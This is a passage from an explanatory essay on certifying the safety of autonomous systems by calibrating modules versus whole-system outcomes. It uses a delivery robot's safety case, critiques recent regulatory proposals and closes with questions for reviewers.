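Here z is the type of situation, l describes how the module behaves, and the sum runs over all combinations of z and l. An engineer estimates the first factor by running the downstream modules, and the last factor from how often each situation arises. If the total must stay below α, the equation limits how often the module may behave badly.

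Nobody can set a calibration standard for a detector without knowing the tracker that uses its output to decide whether an object is really there. In an invented example, one tracker errs on 1% of objects when the detector's confidence scores are accurate and on 20% when they are not, while a better tracker errs on 1% and 4%. To keep the system's error rate within 2%, the scores can be inaccurate for at most about 5% of objects with the first tracker and about 33% with the second.

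In an extended version of their 2024 paper, Deglurkar and colleagues found this pattern in a Boeing system that warns pilots of vehicles on the runway. As the detector's calibration error grew, the simplest tracker's results worsened most sharply, while those of two trackers that used the recent history of confidence scores worsened less. They conclude that evaluating a standalone module's calibration is not enough.

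They also tested a driving system on 12,452 recorded moments, comparing each planner with one that knew what the nearest road user would do. With the same measure of uncertainty, a planner that kept its lane when unsure came about 8 cm closer to other road users on average than this informed planner, and one that moved away when unsure stayed about 3 cm further off. The differences are small, and the recorded road users could not react. The method also makes no allowance for sampling error in its probability estimates, so it can guide a design but does not give a certified bound.

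### The argument for calibrating the outcome

Calibrating the outcome avoids these difficulties. There are no separate limits to add up, the calibration missions already reflect any correlation between module errors, and errors that harm nobody add nothing to the loss.

*Perceive With Confidence* shows how much the last point can matter. Its experiment changed how strongly the planner favoured getting closer to its goal, and ran the planner with both versions of the detector in 100 rooms.

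| Detector calibrated on | Inflation | Planner's weight on nearing the goal | Rooms with a misdetection | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average view | 0.05 m | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average view | 0.05 m | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst view | 0.75 m | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst view | 0.75 m | 10 | 2% | 0% |

With an inflation of 0.05 m, misdetections rose while collisions fell. Suppose an engineer applies learn-then-test to the collisions, with a target rate of 15% and at most a 1% chance of certifying a planner that exceeds it. A planner with two collisions in 100 rooms has a p-value of about 0.00002 and is certified. One with 14 has a p-value of 0.46 and is rejected, although both use the same detector. The certified robot needs to move the sides of its boxes outward by only 5 cm, even though it misses part of an obstacle in most rooms.

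The system route also gives a tighter bound for the cautious robot. At 99% confidence, 100 rooms without a collision bound the risk at 4.5%, compared with 15% from the module guarantee. If a developer had instead run the whole system in the 400 calibration rooms without a collision, the bound would have been 1.1%. But the system-level bounds hold only for the planner that the researchers ran, whereas the 15% bound holds for any planner that meets the conditions.

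| | Module route | System route |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer calibrates | Inflation of the detector's boxes | Any setting, against the harm done |
| One case | A room, seen from 2,000 positions | A complete mission |
| Harmless misses | Count in full | Count as zero |
| Late braking | Ruled out by assumption | Counts if it occurs in calibration |
| After a planner update | The bound holds if the new planner meets the conditions | The engineer must test again |
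| Assumption that is hardest to defend | The planner never hits anything it has detected | Calibration missions resemble those in service |

Calibrating on outcomes removes the need to infer harm from a module's error rate, but the result depends more on which missions are sampled. For chairs in a room, a sample of rooms is enough, because the chairs stay put whatever the robot does. On a street, the sample also has to include people's reactions to the robot, which are much harder to reproduce. Module guarantees have the same problem, because the collision guarantee depends on obstacles standing still.

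### Objections to the system route

*The bound holds for one version only.* If the developer changes the planner, the old collision record no longer describes the robot. Certifying a single margin again at a 1% target takes at least 299 missions without a collision, or about 100 hours of simulated driving, which a developer can run in parallel overnight. The risk also justifies retesting. In the experiment above, one change to the planner's weights moved the collision rate from 14% to 2%, and the reverse change would have been just as easy to make. The objection is stronger when tests need a track or supervised driving, since weekly updates would then be impractical.

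*A system-level bound does not locate faults.* An engineer cannot tell from four collisions in 999 missions whether the detector, the predictor or the brakes failed. In a simulator, the engineer can rerun those four missions with the true positions in place of the detector's output, and then with the true movements in place of the predictor's. If three collisions disappear with the true positions, the detector is the place to start. The result can be ambiguous, because a collision that needed two errors disappears when the engineer corrects either one. After the engineer repairs the robot in response to these missions, the next certification needs fresh ones.

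*A system-level bound covers only the harm that the loss measures.* If a bus brakes hard and stops short of the robot, its passengers may fall even though the collision loss is zero. The module route shares this weakness, since a perfectly accurate detector does not prevent the bus from braking. The system route does make it easy to add a known harm to the loss, such as blocked exits. Neither route finds harms that nobody listed, so the developer also needs a hazard analysis before deployment and a way to collect complaints afterwards.

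Calibrating a system's loss directly requires episodes that the engineer can rerun. For a detector, recorded images with labels may be enough, as in the study by Andéol and colleagues. For a collision loss, the robot has to drive each mission at each margin. But a module guarantee strong enough to bound collisions has similar requirements. *Perceive With Confidence* also used a simulator, and needed 2,000 views of each of 400 rooms, 800,000 in all. Where no simulator is good enough, the engineer can choose a single margin from development data and test that one in the real world. If even the first real episodes are too dangerous to run, a module guarantee combined with a cautious planner may be all the developer can offer.

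### Using both routes

These objections are mostly reasons to keep module guarantees as supporting evidence. An engineer could start with the wide inflation from a worst-view calibration, test it on complete missions, and then test narrower inflations in an order fixed beforehand to see how much of the caution is unnecessary. If the robot collides at the widest inflation more often than the calibrated detector should miss something, some of the collisions probably have another cause, such as late braking.

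The two kinds of evidence can also cover different parts of the job. In a corridor containing only furniture, the module argument may be enough, and it still holds if the planner changes. Among people, where the planner's timing matters, the developer can calibrate on outcomes. If a mission can include both settings, their risks add up, so the developer has to divide the risk target between them.

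After deployment, module statistics give earlier warning than system-level losses. If a detector starts missing twice as many objects, its miss rate shows the change long before a rare collision does. The analysis by Deglurkar and colleagues indicates how much the detector can deteriorate before the system is likely to miss its target. The developer can set an alarm at that level and recertify the system when it sounds.

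### Writing the claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an artefact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

For the delivery robot, a developer could write the following. The 999 simulated missions come from the running example, and the street missions are also invented.

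| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On daytime deliveries in the city centre, version 4.2 of the robot, with a margin of 0.6 m, collides with a person, vehicle or object on at most 1% of missions. |
| Argument | If a margin's simulated risk were above 1%, learn-then-test would certify it in at most 5% of calibrations. Real missions end in collisions no more often than simulated ones. |
| Evidence | Four of 999 simulated missions ended in a collision at 0.6 m (p = 0.029). A record dated before the runs lists the six margins and their order. A supervisor accompanied 150 street missions at 0.6 m, with no collisions and no interventions. |
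| Assumptions | The missions are independent draws from the deliveries the robot will make. The software stays the same. The robot remains in its depot outside the stated hours and area. |

The weak point is the second sentence of the argument, because the 999 missions are evidence only about the simulator. The 150 street missions alone support a risk of at most about 2%, with 95% confidence. A reviewer who doubts the simulator can accept the claim at 2%, or ask for more street missions, to a total of at least 299 without a collision. The developer should fix that total beforehand. The simulator would still have been useful, because it let the developer try a margin of 0.3 m without driving that close to anybody.

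The claim also doesn't cover injuries, which a regulator will want to know about. A fleet that makes 100,000 deliveries a year could have 1,000 collisions and stay within the 1% limit, so injuries need a separate claim. Even if none of the 999 simulated missions had injured anyone, they could not support an upper bound on the injury rate below about 0.3%.

### Recent proposals

Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases from aviation or nuclear power do not transfer easily to AI. Engineers of those systems work from a specification and can list failures in advance, while developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Many tasks have no settled right answer to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. If an application runs on another company's model, that company may change the model without notice.

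A statistical bound does not solve the first problem, because a calibration set contains no examples of abilities that nobody has looked for. It can help with the second if people can agree on what counts as harm even when they disagree about the best answer. The third makes the bound useless unless the supplier keeps a fixed version of the model available, because the losses were recorded on a model that may no longer exist.

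The proposal also includes a registry of safety cases, where regulators could trace changes between versions. For calibrated systems, the registry would be most useful if it kept every certification attempt, including failed ones. A reviewer could then see whether a 5% failure allowance applied to one test or to ten.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using a bound of this kind to decide whether a system may enter the market. They argue that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require evidence of safety without defining an acceptable risk in numbers. In their framework, an authority first fixes the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit. Any material update or change in operating conditions requires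 a new test.

One example is an emergency braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, a standard borrowed from aviation. The authority divides this budget among causes of failure, such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. For each image in which the network correctly finds a pedestrian, the developer generates many disturbed copies and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If those scores are normally distributed, or can be transformed to be, the developer uses the fitted distribution to estimate the probability of failure for that image. The developer then averages these probabilities over all the images and adds a margin for error from Hoeffding's inequality.

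The example is a proof of concept with no measured result, and its target looks out of reach. Levy and Perl say the developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give the number. For a bound of one in a billion at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images even if the estimated failure rate is zero. Processing them at a billion images a second would take 73 years. The exact binomial test would need 4.6 billion images without a failure.

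The fitted curve cannot make up the difference. On small networks, the method's estimates were within 1% of the exact failure probability, which is good for ordinary purposes but is little evidence of accuracy to one in a billion. Extending a normal curve that far also requires a strong assumption, as does extrapolating from near misses to collisions. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails when the scores are not normally distributed, and suggest conformal methods for future work.

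More importantly for the choice of route, the test certifies only a module. It starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians the network misses in undisturbed images. It also leaves out brakes that respond late, and it compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour without converting one into the other. A regulator could keep the first stage, in which the authority publishes the limit before anyone tests the system, and use learn-then-test on whole missions for the second.

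### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with the safety case and access to the test records can check the following points without repeating the calibration.

1. **Which harms leave the loss at zero?** The reviewer can score past incidents and complaints with the developer's own definition. If an injury scores zero, the bound does not cover that kind of harm.
2. **Does anything act after the calibrated part?** Feng and colleagues calibrated the blocking of a phone agent's actions, but a later module released some of the blocked actions. A harm rate that is higher for the complete system than for the calibrated part reveals this mistake.
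3. **What is one case?** If n is larger than the number of separate drives, robots or people, the developer has probably counted related observations as independent ones.
4. **Which guarantee does the number come from?** At a 1% target, conformal risk control tolerates nine collisions in 999 missions and learn-then-test four. A certificate with seven collisions and a statement of "95% confidence" has mixed them up.
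5. **Did the developer fix the candidate settings before the test?** The list and its order should carry an earlier date than the first calibration run. A margin of 0.57 m among candidates in steps of 0.1 m suggests that somebody added it after seeing results.
6. **Is the fallback safe, and how often does the system use it?** A loss of zero by definition, with no test of what happens to people when the robot stops or hands over, is a warning sign. So is a missing acceptance rate, since a robot that never leaves its depot meets every collision target.
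7. **Where does the harm fall?** The reviewer can ask for the collisions by district, hour and type of person. If most of them come from a small share of the missions, the average hides a group that needs its own target.
8. **What connects the tests to real use?** If all the evidence is simulated and no separate claim concerns the simulator, the bound does not yet apply to the street. The mix of situations in the service logs should also match the mix in the calibration set.
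9. **Is this the system that the developer tested?** The reviewer should compare the version numbers of every module, including models from outside suppliers. If a supplier cannot name a fixed version, nobody can show that the calibrated system is the one in service.
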